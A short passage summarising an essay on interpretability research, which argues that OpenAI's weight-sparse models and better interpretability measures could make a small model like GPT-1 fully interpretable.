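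Some researchers still pursue the original aim, but on much smaller models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the weight-sparse models trained at OpenAI show a way forward. It concedes that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are generally much less interpretable than those in the chosen circuits. It suggests that researchers could produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model OpenAI released in 2018, if they had better measures of interpretability and worked steadily to improve them.
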